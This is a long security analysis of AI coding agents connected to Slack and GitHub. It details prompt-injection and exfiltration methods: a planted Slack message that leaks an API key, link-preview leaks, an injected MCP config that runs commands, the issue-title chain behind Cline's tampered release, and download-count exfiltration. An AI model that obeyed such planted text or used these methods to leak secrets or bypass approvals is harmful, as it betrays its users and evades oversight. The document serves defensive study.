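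Copilot takes the MCP servers for a Slack session from the default repositories, so they also determine which outside tools it has. This can reintroduce the confused deputy problem. If the repository's administrator connects the error tracker with a key that can read customer records, an engineer with write access to the code could have Copilot fetch those records without having a tracker account. This is possible because GitHub checks the requester's rights to the repository, and the key is part of the repository's configuration. GitHub advises reviewing the tools and the data they expose before enabling a server.

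Copilot's coding agent works in a temporary environment behind a firewall, which is on by default and blocks connections to unauthorised hosts. Since April, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), an organisation's administrators have been able to set the firewall and its list of permitted hosts for all repositories. Unless they do, each repository's administrators choose its settings and can switch the firewall off. The firewall can therefore be on for some of a company's repositories and off for others, and the Slack channel doesn't show which setting applies.

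A different approval step comes before the merge. GitHub Actions can run tests automatically on a pull request, and these runs may have access to passwords and keys that the agent's sandbox lacks. If a hidden instruction led Copilot to write malicious code, that code could read those secrets during a test. By default, the runs don't start until someone with write access approves them, and GitHub tells reviewers to check changes to the files that define the runs especially carefully. This is inconvenient because nobody knows whether Copilot's fix passes the tests until someone approves the run. Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn off the approval requirement (GitHub, *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026).

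### How Slack Code organises the work

In Slack Code, the agent creates and names a channel for a task, carries over the context of the original conversation and links back to it. Once Copilot has opened the channel, people can steer the session only from there. The agent posts its progress and can archive the channel when the work is done, leaving a searchable record.

Channel members can open a diff showing the lines of code the agent has added and removed, and comment on a single line or send several comments together as a review. A sidebar label shows whether the agent is working, idle, finished or stuck and waiting for a person. To interrupt it, a member hovers over the "Working…" badge, clicks the stop button and types a new instruction. Salesforce says anyone in the channel can do this, so the product manager could halt Copilot even though she cannot order a change.

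GitHub's check for write access limits who can have the code changed, but not who can see the change in Slack. A diff, like a reply that quotes source code, shows private code to everyone in the channel. According to Slack's help pages, anyone can join a public code channel, and members of the original conversation can join a private one. Any member can then add more people or other agents. Slack presents it as an advantage that people without access to the development environment can comment on the work.

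### Who enforces sign-off

Gizmodo's *Slack Has (of Course) Launched a Vibe Coding Tool* quotes Slack spokesperson Gianna Dimick saying at the launch that Slack Code requires "human sign-off on high-stakes actions like merging code to production". Slack was less strict in its own post, writing that high-stakes changes "can route to a person for a fast approval". Under that wording, a change could reach production without sign-off unless someone has arranged for it to go to a person.

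Slack's documentation supports the looser version. The help pages say that members can sign off on an agent's output, but they don't describe any setting for naming an approver, requiring a set number of approvals or blocking a merge. Slack's developer blog lists approvals among the things that work within Slack, and agents can post interactive controls in the channel. The agent's maker decides what an "approve" button there does.

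For code on GitHub, the rules a company can enforce are set in the repository. GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* lists the conditions an administrator can require before a merge, including approval from a given number of people with write permission or from the designated owner of the affected files. These conditions apply to a protected branch whether Copilot, Claude or Devin wrote the code, except for the additional approval, which GitHub attaches to Copilot's app identity.

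| Control | Who enforces it | Can a company do without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write access to have Copilot change code | GitHub | No such setting in the documentation |
| A person must merge Copilot's pull request | GitHub | No such setting in the documentation |
| Required approvals | GitHub, if an administrator sets them | Yes, by requiring none |
| One more approval for Copilot's work from channels | GitHub, where it already requires at least one | Yes |
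| A click before automated tests run | GitHub | Yes, repository by repository |
| Sign-off in the code channel | The team and the agent's maker | Yes |

The distinction matters in Salesforce's own example, where a product manager asks an agent for a fix, then brings in an engineer, who checks the diff and tells the agent to open a pull request and merge it to production. Copilot could not do the last step because GitHub does not let it merge. With another agent, the engineer's message in the channel might be the only approval, unless the repository requires one before merging. Dimick's statement is true for companies that have set up their repositories this way, but Slack cannot ensure it for others.

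### Whether IT has anything to configure

Slack also tells customers that its permissions and controls carry over to Slack Code, so IT "doesn't need to configure or audit anything new". Salesforce adds that there are no new identities to manage. This is a fair description of Slack's channels, because a code channel follows the same membership rules as any other and Slack admits only agents from its own Marketplace.

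That description is wrong for the system as a whole. When GitHub launched its part, a company had to enable the Copilot agent in its policies, install or upgrade the Slack app, and have each user link an account. Administrators of enterprise repositories also had to decide which ones to expose. According to a late-August version of GitHub's *Enabling or disabling cloud sandboxes for your organization or enterprise*, sandbox access was off by default, so an owner also had to turn it on. Somebody must manage Copilot's app identity too, since GitHub wrote an approval rule for it. Claude Tag needs even more preparation, with service accounts and bundles for each set of channels.

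GitHub has since removed some of this work by dropping the separate access setting for sandboxes and turning on the policy that governs Copilot's cloud sessions by default for organisations, though an owner can turn it off. This makes Slack's claim about configuration more accurate and its claim about auditing less so. Employees may now be able to start these sessions without an administrator having decided to allow them. Someone still needs to check which repositories require no approvals, which have lost their firewall, and who can read the diffs.

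### Approval in a busy channel

TNW's *Slack launches Slack Code, where teams and AI agents build together* objects that "a thumbs up in a busy channel is not a code review". A reaction does not record which version of the code the person looked at, or whether they looked at it at all, and it may come from someone who cannot read code. An engineer may also find it harder to say no when a product manager calls them in at the end, with the preview already working and colleagues waiting, than when reviewing alone.

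GitHub counts an approval only if it comes from a reviewer with write permission, so thumbs-up reactions in Slack don't count. Administrators can also have GitHub cancel approvals when the code changes afterwards. This matters in a shared session, where requests keep coming. Suppose an engineer approves the refund fix, and half an hour later a colleague asks Copilot to tidy up the login page in the same pull request. Without this option, the engineer's approval can still apply to the login changes, which the engineer never saw. GitHub automatically cancels Copilot's own approvals when the code changes.

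No ruleset can make a reviewer read carefully, and researchers have studied whether reviewers catch errors even when they do read. Other people in the channel may catch some errors. A product manager who tries the preview can see that the refund button is on the wrong page, which an engineer reading the diff might miss, but she is unlikely to notice that the new code no longer checks signatures. TechRepublic's article on Slack Code makes a similar point, that visible coding is not automatically good coding and that companies must decide how much human review they need.

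Slack's evidence for the benefits is mostly about speed. By its own count, more than 70% of code channels open and close within a day, which it describes as the time from idea to merged pull request. It does not say how many of those changes reviewers sent back or teams later undid.

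## Attacks that arrive through Slack messages

An attack through Slack can cause harm before anyone reviews a pull request, or without producing any code. Between August 2024 and September 2026, security researchers reported several weaknesses in tools connected to Slack. Some let an attacker's text mislead a tool that an authorised person was using, while others let the wrong person or program start the agent. The evidence consists of demonstrations and vulnerability reports, none of which identifies a customer who lost data.

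### Slack AI and the planted message

Slack AI let people ask questions about the messages in their workspace. It was not a coding agent, but it combined text that only the person asking could read with text that any colleague could write. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, which the security company published in August 2024, describes an attack in five steps:

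1. An employee saves an API key, a kind of password for software, in a private channel.
2. The attacker, who has an ordinary account in the same workspace, creates a public channel with no other members and posts an instruction there.
3. The employee asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI searches everything the employee may read, including public channels they never joined, and retrieves both messages.
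4. Slack AI follows the attacker's instruction and answers with a false error message and a link. The link's address contains the key.
5. The employee clicks, and the attacker finds the key in the log of their own web server.

The attacker got the key without opening the private channel. Slack AI read the channel using the employee's access, and the employee sent the key out by clicking. Slack's permissions controlled who could read each message, but nothing stopped a message in one channel from determining what Slack AI did with a secret from another.

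The employee would have had trouble working out what had happened, because Slack AI cited only the private channel as its source and the attacker's message did not appear on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, PromptArmor made Slack AI show a phishing link to someone who had asked for a summary of a colleague's messages. This time, the answer cited the attacker's channel.

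PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August 2024. Five days later, Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient and that any member of a workspace is supposed to be able to search its public channels. This explained why Slack AI could read the planted message, but not why it followed the instructions in it. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack (2024) deployed a patch the same day without saying what it changed. Slack said that the attack worked only in very limited circumstances and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. This is weak evidence that nobody had used the attack, because Slack made the statement only one day after publication and the attack left few traces.

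The attacker needed an account in the workspace, so outsiders could not carry out the attack. PromptArmor expected that to change, because Slack AI had started reading uploaded files on the day of the report. An employee could then bring in the hidden instruction by uploading a PDF from outside. PromptArmor had finished its tests before the change and did not try this.

### Link previews as a way out

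The Slack AI attack required someone to click a link, but an agent that posts messages can leak data without a click because Slack's servers automatically open many links to fetch a title and picture for the preview. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had warned about this by August 2024, when Willison (2024) passed on his advice that apps should turn off previews for the messages they post.

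In May 2025 Rehberger found the problem in an MCP server for Slack that Anthropic had published as a reference for other developers. His post *Security Advisory*, on the blog Embrace The Red, describes two demonstrations. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to analyse a source file containing invisible characters that the model read as instructions. Claude Code took an API key from the project's settings and posted a link in Slack with the key in the URL. Slack opened the link to generate a preview, which sent the key to the attacker's server. In the other, a user asked Claude's desktop app to summarise a document, and the document led the app to leak a message from a different Slack channel in the same way.

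Anyone who could get a file, web page or message in front of the agent could have written the instruction. In these demonstrations, the instruction arrived in a file and a document, and the data left through Slack. A Slack message could also have carried the instruction.

Rehberger points out that limiting the server to posting in a single private channel would not have helped, because Slack opens the link however few people can see the channel. Even a careful administrator might have relied on that limit and allowed the server to post without asking for confirmation. Egress control on the agent's sandbox would not catch the preview request, which comes from Slack's servers, so the preview setting matters even when the sandbox can contact almost nothing. Pluto excluded Slack's preview requests when it measured Claude Tag's network limits, so its results don't show whether a link that Claude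 itself posts could leak data.

Rehberger's fix was two lines of code that switch off previews, but Anthropic never applied it. He reported the flaw on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server on 29 May, although he could not tell whether the report was the reason. Anthropic agreed to let him publish but had no plans to patch its archived servers, so anyone who kept using the Slack server had to fix it themselves. People were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week, though that figure probably overstates the number of users because automated builds download the same package repeatedly.

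### CurXecute: from a Slack channel to a developer's computer

The CurXecute flaw was in Cursor's code editor, which runs on the developer's own machine, not in the cloud agent that people tag in Slack. It shows that an injected instruction can do much more when the agent can change its own settings.

*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes a developer who has connected Cursor to Slack through an MCP server. An attacker posts a message in a public channel, and Cursor fetches it while working. The message causes the agent to add an entry to the file that lists the developer's MCP servers. Each entry includes a command for starting a server, and Cursor ran that command with all the developer's rights on that computer as soon as the entry appeared.

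Cursor saved the file before showing the developer the proposed edit, so the command ran before the developer could reject it. Abu's demonstration used a harmless command that created an empty file. A criminal could have used the same flaw to steal data or install ransomware.

Cursor's advisory, which SecurityWeek quotes, explains the failure slightly differently. The editor asked for approval before changing an existing settings file of this kind. According to Vulners' *CVE-2025-54135 Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files*, it did not ask before creating a new one. In both accounts, an approval step existed but did not stop the action that ran the attacker's command.

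Aim Labs, where Abu worked, reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a fix the next day. According to The Hacker News (2025), the fix reached users in version 1.3 on 29 July, three days before Abu published. The official vulnerability entry lists every version below 1.3.9 as affected, so 1.3.9 is the safer minimum when checking an old installation. The flaw scored 8.6 out of 10 for severity. Tenable states that nobody exploited it before the disclosure.

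If the command had run in a remote sandbox, it could not have reached the developer's personal files, but it would still have had access to the company's code and any connections the sandbox had.

### OpenClaw: people the operator had excluded

An attacker doesn't need a cleverly worded message if the agent accepts commands from unauthorized users. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and control through chat apps. Its operator can list the Slack users who may start it. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), published on 26 September, versions before 2026.8.1 did not enforce that list properly in group direct messages.

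Someone the operator had excluded could therefore give the agent work in a group message and use tools and data meant only for people on the list. This is the simplest form of the confused deputy problem. The attacker needed an ordinary account and no help from anyone else, which contributed to the flaw's severity score of 8.7. OpenClaw's developers fixed the check in version 2026.8.1. OffSeq's entry describes the flaw and the fix but doesn't report a demonstration or an attack on a user.

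A chat app has many ways of delivering a message to an agent, and developers must check the sender in each of them. OpenClaw's Slack component had already failed in several others:

- NVD's *CVE-2026-28392* (2026) describes typed commands that the agent accepted from anyone who could send it a direct message, if the operator had left direct messages open.
- CVELogic's *Slack interactive callbacks could skip configured sender checks in some shared-workspace flows* concerns responses to interactive elements such as buttons.
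- GitLab's *CVE-2026-32895* (2026) covers the notices Slack sends when, for example, someone edits or deletes a message.
- In GitLab's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026), the list could match display names, which a Slack account may be able to change. An excluded person could then pass as a permitted one. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* (2026) rates this at 8.6.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026) reports that before version 2026.4.2, when a permitted user replied in a thread, OpenClaw's agent also received messages from excluded people in that thread. OpenClaw's developers treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it. GitHub's Copilot passes the whole thread to the agent by design, and Claude Tag includes excluded members' replies as labelled background. OpenClaw's stricter rule gives an attacker fewer opportunities, but it also hides useful information from the agent, such as the contractor's steps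 to reproduce the refund fault.

Even a correct list has limits. According to CVELogic, OpenClaw's maintainers do not support separating mutually hostile users on one installation and tell people who do not trust each other to run separate ones. A company that connects one OpenClaw agent to a channel of engineers and outside contractors is using it in a way its developers did not design it for.

### The dispute over Claude Tag and posts by bots

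Tego AI (2026), which sells runtime controls for AI agents, announced on 14 July that Claude Tag could take instructions from posts by other programs. When a person mentions Claude in Slack, Slack normally stores a reference to the agent's account. If a monitoring program copies "@Claude" from a web form into a channel, the mention may be plain text without that reference. Tego's researchers saw Claude Tag respond to these plain-text mentions.

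In their demonstration, a bot posted messages with instructions for Claude to retrieve information from a connected internal system, publish it in Slack and then delete the original. Claude did so through the connection the organisation had given it. In the refund example, a customer could therefore address the company's agent by typing its name into the form, provided the alert repeated the text.

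According to Tego, Anthropic classified the report as "informative", which usually means a report is useful but does not require a security fix. Anthropic also disputed that such text, or any message from a bot, starts a Claude Tag session by default. Pluto Security agreed with Anthropic on this point. It noted that Slack marks messages posted through its programming interface with the identity of the app that sent them, and reported that Claude ignores those messages and acts only on what a human types.

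Both companies' accounts may be correct, because Claude Tag could start work without a mention. A July version of Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* explained that Claude replied to ordinary channel messages when it judged a reply was warranted. The page also listed messages that never get a reply, such as those in channels shared with another company, but the list did not include posts by bots. If automatic replies were on in Tego's channel, Claude may have treated the bot's post as a task worth picking up. That would be consistent with both Anthropic's statement that the text did not count as a mention and Tego's statement that it led to action.

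Pluto's result also fits this explanation. Claude turns off automatic replies by itself in a channel that gives it nothing to respond to, and this could easily happen in a test workspace. If it happened in Pluto's channel, Pluto's bot messages would have had no effect.

Anthropic's reference to the default configuration is ambiguous. Its June documentation presented automatic replies as normal behaviour, but *Best practices for using @Claude* says that by default Claude answers only when someone tags it, and that an administrator can turn on proactive replies where they are unavailable. Two workspaces could therefore have behaved differently even though both owners understood their settings to be the default.

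Two other differences could produce the same conflict. A bot posting in a thread that Claude had already joined could redirect a session that a person had started. Someone may also have asked Claude, in plain language, to watch the channel, a feature Anthropic offers that lets Claude read new messages and act on them. In both cases, Anthropic could accurately say that the bot had not started the session. Automatic replies seem the most likely cause because they require no earlier step by a person.

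A tester could settle the question in a new workspace with one connection, to a disposable record. The tester would send Claude the same harmless request, to add a marker word to the record, while varying four things:

| What varies | Versions to test |
|---|---|
| Sender | A person, a Slack workflow, a bot account, an incoming webhook (an address to which outside programs send posts) |
| Form of the name | Plain text, a real mention |
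| Place | A new message in the channel, a reply in a thread where Claude is active |
| Automatic replies | On, off |

This gives 32 combinations. The model's judgement can vary between runs, so each combination needs repeating, and running each one 20 times would take 640 messages. The tester should note separately whether Claude replied and whether it changed the record, since a refusal is also a reply. If plain text posted by a webhook as a new message changes the record while automatic replies are off, Tego has identified the trigger correctly. If the record changes only while automatic replies are on, they are the cause.

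According to Anthropic's current documentation for Claude Tag, Claude can reply to a program's post containing "@Claude". In channels shared with another company, Claude does not reply to such posts, but it still reads them as background when a person next mentions it. The documentation does not establish what happened in July, or whether Claude would now carry out a bot's request to delete something.

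Text in the channel can now also start work without mentioning the agent. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes Claude noticing one engineer's theory and another's evidence, then opening an investigation although neither had mentioned it.

Tego recommends keeping Claude out of channels that receive text from outside the company and limiting Claude's connections to read-only access where possible. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion in Tego's demonstration, but not the publication of the internal information. Tego has a commercial interest in this advice, but the advice is sound whichever company is right about July.

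### How often models resist, and why attackers try again

Several of these attacks depend on the model obeying text it should have treated as information. Current models often refuse, as Claude did in Pluto's tests, but a small number of refusals is weak evidence that failures are rare. If a model refuses 30 attacks out of 30, its true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

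Results are more mixed in larger tests. OpenClaw's security documentation cites a 2026 test arena with 272,000 attacks in 41 scenarios, where success rates varied by model. It warns that smaller and older models are still much easier to steer. It also cites published results in which human attackers who adapted to the best available defences succeeded more than 80% of the time.

These results come from different kinds of test. A fixed benchmark sends every model the same prepared texts, so its success rate reflects attacks that don't adapt to the model's responses. A human attacker reads the refusal, rewrites the text and tries again. The figure above 80% measures the success of these repeated attempts, and does not mean that four out of five hidden instructions succeed.

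Repeated attempts improve an attacker's odds even if the attacker learns nothing from the failures. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1% and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
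|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. Suppose one text in a hundred always works on a certain model and the others never do. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, while one who sends 100 different texts has about a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts, and a company that notices the first attempt and blocks the sender can stop the rest.

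Attackers can easily make repeated attempts through chat. A customer can submit the refund form many times, and PromptArmor's planted message could have worked any time someone asked Slack AI a related question. The company's own automation can also multiply the attempts. At Cognition, a dozen alerts about one deployment started a dozen Devin sessions. If every alert had contained the same hidden instruction, an attacker would have had a dozen attempts. With an independent 1% chance of success in each session, the chance of at least one success would have been about 11%.

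OpenClaw's documentation recommends choosing a resistant model as the first and easiest layer of defence, then using enforced limits for any action with consequences the operator could not accept. A read-only database key, for example, does not let an agent delete a table, even if an attacker persuades the model to try. Tal Melamed, Tego's chief technology officer, makes the same argument about safety classifiers, which he considers useful but thinks should not be the final authority over what an agent may do.

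## Attacks on agents started by public issues and comments

Many open-source projects run a coding agent that starts when someone opens an issue on GitHub (a public bug report or request) or comments on one. The agent may label the issue, answer it or propose a fix. It usually runs in GitHub Actions, the same build pipeline that tests the project's code and publishes new versions. Like an agent in a Slack channel, it starts in response to text, works in the background and has credentials for the code. But on a public project, anyone with a GitHub account can write that text.

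In February 2026 someone used a stolen release key to publish a tampered version of Cline, a popular coding tool. The attacker probably got in through an automated agent that read every new issue, a weakness a researcher had already reported. This attack reached users, unlike the Slack cases, which were demonstrations and vulnerability reports.

### How an issue could lead to a tampered release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install in their editor or run from the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a second agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to triage (sort and answer) incoming issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan described the weakness this created under his account name, adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*. The maintainers' account came from Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*. Together they describe a chain of trust with five links:

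1. The triage agent started on every new issue, whoever wrote it. By default, Claude Code's GitHub integration responds only to people with write access to the repository, but Cline's maintainers had switched this off.
2. The issue's title went straight into the agent's instructions, and the agent could run commands on the build machine. A stranger could therefore use the title to get a program of their own to run there.
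3. The triage job shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. The nightly job took files from the cache even if the triage job had put them there.
4. The nightly job had the keys for publishing Cline in two stores for editor extensions and on npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages.
5. Those keys worked for finished versions as well as test versions, so whoever held them could send an update to all of Cline's users.

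The triage job could not change Cline's code and had no release keys, so anyone who reviewed only that job could reasonably have judged it low-risk.

Khan tested the first step on a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5, the model Cline had chosen, ran his planted program in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made.

### Eight hours on npm

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel. He also sent emails and a message to Cline's chief executive, but nobody dealt with the report. He published it on 9 February. Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys.

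The next day an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to have working keys for npm and one of the extension stores. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced every key. But the maintainers had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used this token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only substantive change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, the open-source agent, on the user's machine. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that StepSecurity, which monitors npm for suspicious releases, flagged the version 14 minutes later. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the tampered one as deprecated at about the same time. The tampered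 version had been available for about eight hours.

Likhith counts about 4,000 downloads. Nobody has published the number of installations, which could be lower because automated builds and security scanners also download packages. The editor extensions were unaffected because Cline had correctly replaced the keys for those stores on 9 February. Khan's worst case, in which millions of developers automatically receive a malicious update, did not happen.

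The companies involved disagree about how dangerous the unwanted program was. Likhith calls OpenClaw an exceptionally valuable implant because its background service runs permanently and has access to the user's files and commands. Rizwan says it poses no security risk. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), judged the impact low because the tampered package did not install or start the service. Plate's assessment is the most convincing, since Likhith's warning depends on the service running. Still, the attacker could have used the same eight hours to distribute a program that steals passwords.

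It is also unclear how the thief got the token. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February, but could not tell whether that person got in through the triage agent. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that the exact method has not been publicly confirmed. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reconstructs the theft as the work of another bug hunter who found Khan's public test before he had published his findings. This account fits the dates. The triage agent is the most likely entry point, and the maintainers' own explanation starts there, but the evidence for this step is weaker than for the others.

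### Which limits would have stopped the chain

Cline had several of the limits that security advice usually recommends, including read-only access to the code and a job without release keys.

| Limit | At Cline | Effect on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with write access can start the agent | Switched off | Would have kept strangers out at the first step |
| The agent cannot run commands | Missing | Would have kept the attacker's program off the build machine |
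| Read-only access to the code | In place | Protected the source code but not the release keys |
| No release keys in the agent's job | In place | Did not help, because the cache led to a job that had them |
| No shared cache in release jobs | Missing | Would have cut the path to the keys |
| No long-lived release keys | Incomplete | Would have left no stolen key to use on 17 February |
| Maintainers approve production releases | In place | Did not help, because the stolen key could publish without that process |

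The first two would have been the easiest to add. A triage agent needs to read an issue and perhaps attach a label, and Khan recommends giving it only the tools for that. The drawback of the first is that issues from outsiders, which make up most of what a public project has to sort, would wait for a member to start the agent.

The sixth row shows how a good control can fail because an older one is still in use. Cline's earlier releases used trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a package because GitHub confirms which build produced it, so the project needs no stored key. According to Plate (2026), the attacker apparently bypassed this with a long-lived token. In The Hacker News, he advises projects to turn off publishing by token as well as turning on trusted publishing. Even then, an attacker whose program was running inside the nightly job might have published something during that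 run. But Cline had already removed the triage agent by 17 February, so without an old token the attacker would have needed another way in.

Cline told Khan that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval and that this had reduced its exposure. But the requirement applied only to releases made through Cline's own process, and npm accepted the stolen token without that approval. A required pull request review can be bypassed in the same way if the agent can reach a key that publishes or deploys code directly.

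Cline has since removed its AI triage jobs and stopped using caches in any job that handles release keys. It now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing. When the maintainers replace a key, they test that the old one no longer works.

### Checks on who can start the agent

Other researchers had found the same pattern before Cline's case became public. In late 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd* reported that at least five Fortune 500 companies had build pipelines in which an AI agent read strangers' text while holding powerful keys. Daelman works for Aikido Security, which sells a scanner for such flaws. Aikido did not name the companies, but it demonstrated the problem on a private copy of Google's public repository for Gemini CLI, a coding agent, using test keys.

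Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were safer by default because both ran only for people with write access. A project can remove this restriction with one line of configuration. Daelman found that once a stranger could start Claude Code, they could almost always steal a privileged GitHub token. Codex had a second safeguard, which limits what the agent can do on the build machine, and a project had to weaken both safeguards to be vulnerable.

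RyotaK (2026) explains in *Poisoning Claude Code* that Claude Code's default check could be bypassed because it accepted any GitHub App, an account that belongs to a program. Anthropic's developers had treated apps as trusted, presumably because a repository's administrators normally choose which ones to install. But on a public repository, an app can open an issue without being installed there, so a stranger could create an app, have it open an issue and pass the check. OpenClaw's sender checks in Slack failed similarly because they did not cover every way a message could arrive.

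RyotaK of the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security reported this on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. Until then, the default might not have protected Cline either. The potential damage was much larger than in Cline's case because Anthropic ran the same kind of agent on the integration's own repository. An attacker who took over that repository could have passed malicious code to every project using the integration.

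The next day RyotaK reported that Anthropic's official example of an issue-sorting job switched off the write-access check, although Anthropic's security documentation called this a significant risk. Many projects had copied the example. The documentation recommended switching off the check only for jobs with very limited permissions, such as one that can only edit issues.

Even that permission was enough for a two-stage attack. A stranger could first trick the sorting agent into revealing its token, which allowed edits to any issue. The stranger could then wait until a trusted member asked Claude to work on an issue, and rewrite that issue before Claude read it. This second agent had write access to the code, and its request came from someone allowed to make it. Anthropic now has Claude ignore issues and comments edited after the request.

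The two-stage attack worked even though the check on the second agent correctly identified the person asking, because the instructions came from someone else. GitHub's write-access rule for Copilot in Slack has the same limitation, since Copilot reads the whole thread.

### Command checks

Google's Gemini agent could run only four kinds of command: printing text and viewing, commenting on and editing issues. Aikido used these harmless-looking commands to expose the agent's keys. It planted an issue that led the agent to add its own keys to the issue's text, where anyone could read them. The agent had a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change code, but it needed neither to sort issues. Google fixed the flaw within four days.

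RyotaK found a similar weakness in a command for viewing issues. The command accepted a web address as well as an issue number, so a deceived agent could put a secret in the address and send it to an attacker's server. Anthropic wrote a replacement that accepts only a number. By then, RyotaK had reported about 50 ways for an attacker to bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands. Companies can also write rules that forbid Claude Code to use particular commands, but Adversa AI's *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* describes a flaw that let commands bypass those rules without warning the user.

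These failures all happen because the people who write a check on commands have to predict everything a command can do with every possible input, and many ordinary tools can read files or contact other computers. Withholding permissions avoids this problem, because an agent without a Google Cloud token cannot leak one, whichever command it runs.

Google's restrictions failed again in 2026. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories, which used the default configurations. Customers who kept those defaults may have been vulnerable too, though what an attacker could steal would depend on the keys in each customer's pipeline. *Critical Flaws Found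 in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Meged got past Gemini CLI's command restrictions and environment isolation. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended.

### Inherited keys

A program normally passes its environment variables to any program it starts. On build machines, these named values often include keys. An agent may therefore have access to credentials that nobody deliberately gave it.

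RyotaK's attack on Claude Code used one of these. In the standard set-up, the job's GitHub token could only read code. The environment also contained a credential that the job could use to prove its identity to Anthropic and get a stronger token that could change code. An attacker who got the agent to reveal that credential could get the stronger token themselves. An administrator who looked only at the job's GitHub token would have concluded that the agent could not change anything.

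Anthropic responded by removing sensitive variables from the programs that Claude Code starts. Claude Tag goes further by keeping connected services' keys outside the sandbox.

The vendors fixed several of these flaws without telling customers. In April 2026 the researcher Aonan Guan, with help from two colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack that starts with text on GitHub, such as a comment. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* lists Anthropic's code security reviewer, Google's Gemini CLI integration and GitHub's Copilot agent as affected. Guan obtained keys or tokens in each case. Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed sum, but The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that none had published an advisory. Pinning pipelines to a specific version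 is common security advice, but customers who had pinned an older version had no notice that they needed to update.

### Permitted domains and shared files

Claude Code could open any page on huggingface.co, a site where people share AI models, without asking the user. Anthropic had approved the whole domain in advance, even though anyone can upload files there. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains how an attacker could use this to steal data. Hugging Face counts each file's downloads, so an attacker could upload several files and trick an agent into requesting some of them in a pattern that encoded a secret. The attacker could then read the secret from the download counts, without the agent contacting a forbidden site.

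The official record rates this flaw as medium severity and lists versions from 0.2.54 until 2.1.163 as affected. Underhill links the same record to Meged's attack on Claude Code, which he describes as critical because it stole keys and ran commands on Anthropic's build machine. The ratings differ at least partly because the record covers only the domain list, one of several weaknesses that Anthropic patched.

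An egress list therefore gives less protection than it appears to if it includes sites where strangers can publish, such as GitHub and the package registries, which coding agents can rarely work without. Pluto's tests of Claude Tag's network limits did not cover this method. Administrators can reduce the risk by permitting only particular addresses on a site, where the product supports it, or by letting the agent download but not upload. Blocking uploads would not have stopped the Hugging Face method, which used only downloads.

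Meged's attack on Codex used AGENTS.md, a file from which Codex takes standing instructions. In OpenAI's pipeline, one stage of a job could change the file before the next stage read it, so an instruction planted in the first stage could control the later ones. As with Cline's cache, a job that read strangers' text could write something that a later job trusted. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and now documents the file as untrusted input, but Underhill reports that other companies with similar pipelines may still be vulnerable.

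### How far the comparison with chat goes

Strangers normally have no access to a company's Slack channel, so they cannot mention the agent there or read its answer. They therefore lose an easy way to extract data, since several of the attacks on GitHub relied on the agent writing secrets into a public issue or log. An outsider also has to guess which agent the company uses and what it can access, whereas Khan could read Cline's configuration in its public repository.

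Outside text still enters company channels through alerts, support tickets, forwarded mail and guests. An engineer may also post a link to an issue in the company's open-source project, and the agent then reads the same kind of text that Cline's agent read.

Allowing only members to start the agent helps less in team chat than it would have at Cline, because an employee who pastes in a customer's ticket is a member. RyotaK's two-stage attack is the closer comparison, since it also began with a trusted person's legitimate request about text that a stranger had written.

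Stealing data is harder for an attacker without access to the channel, but still possible, because link previews, public pull requests and permitted sites can all carry data out. Some attacks, such as tampering with a release, do not require the attacker to receive anything back.

The most useful lesson for companies from Cline is to check which other jobs rely on files or notes that the agent can change. Claude Tag's workspace notes, which carry over from public channels into private ones, deserve this check. The notes are text rather than programs, so a false note would have to mislead the model to do harm, whereas a planted file in Cline's cache ran automatically.

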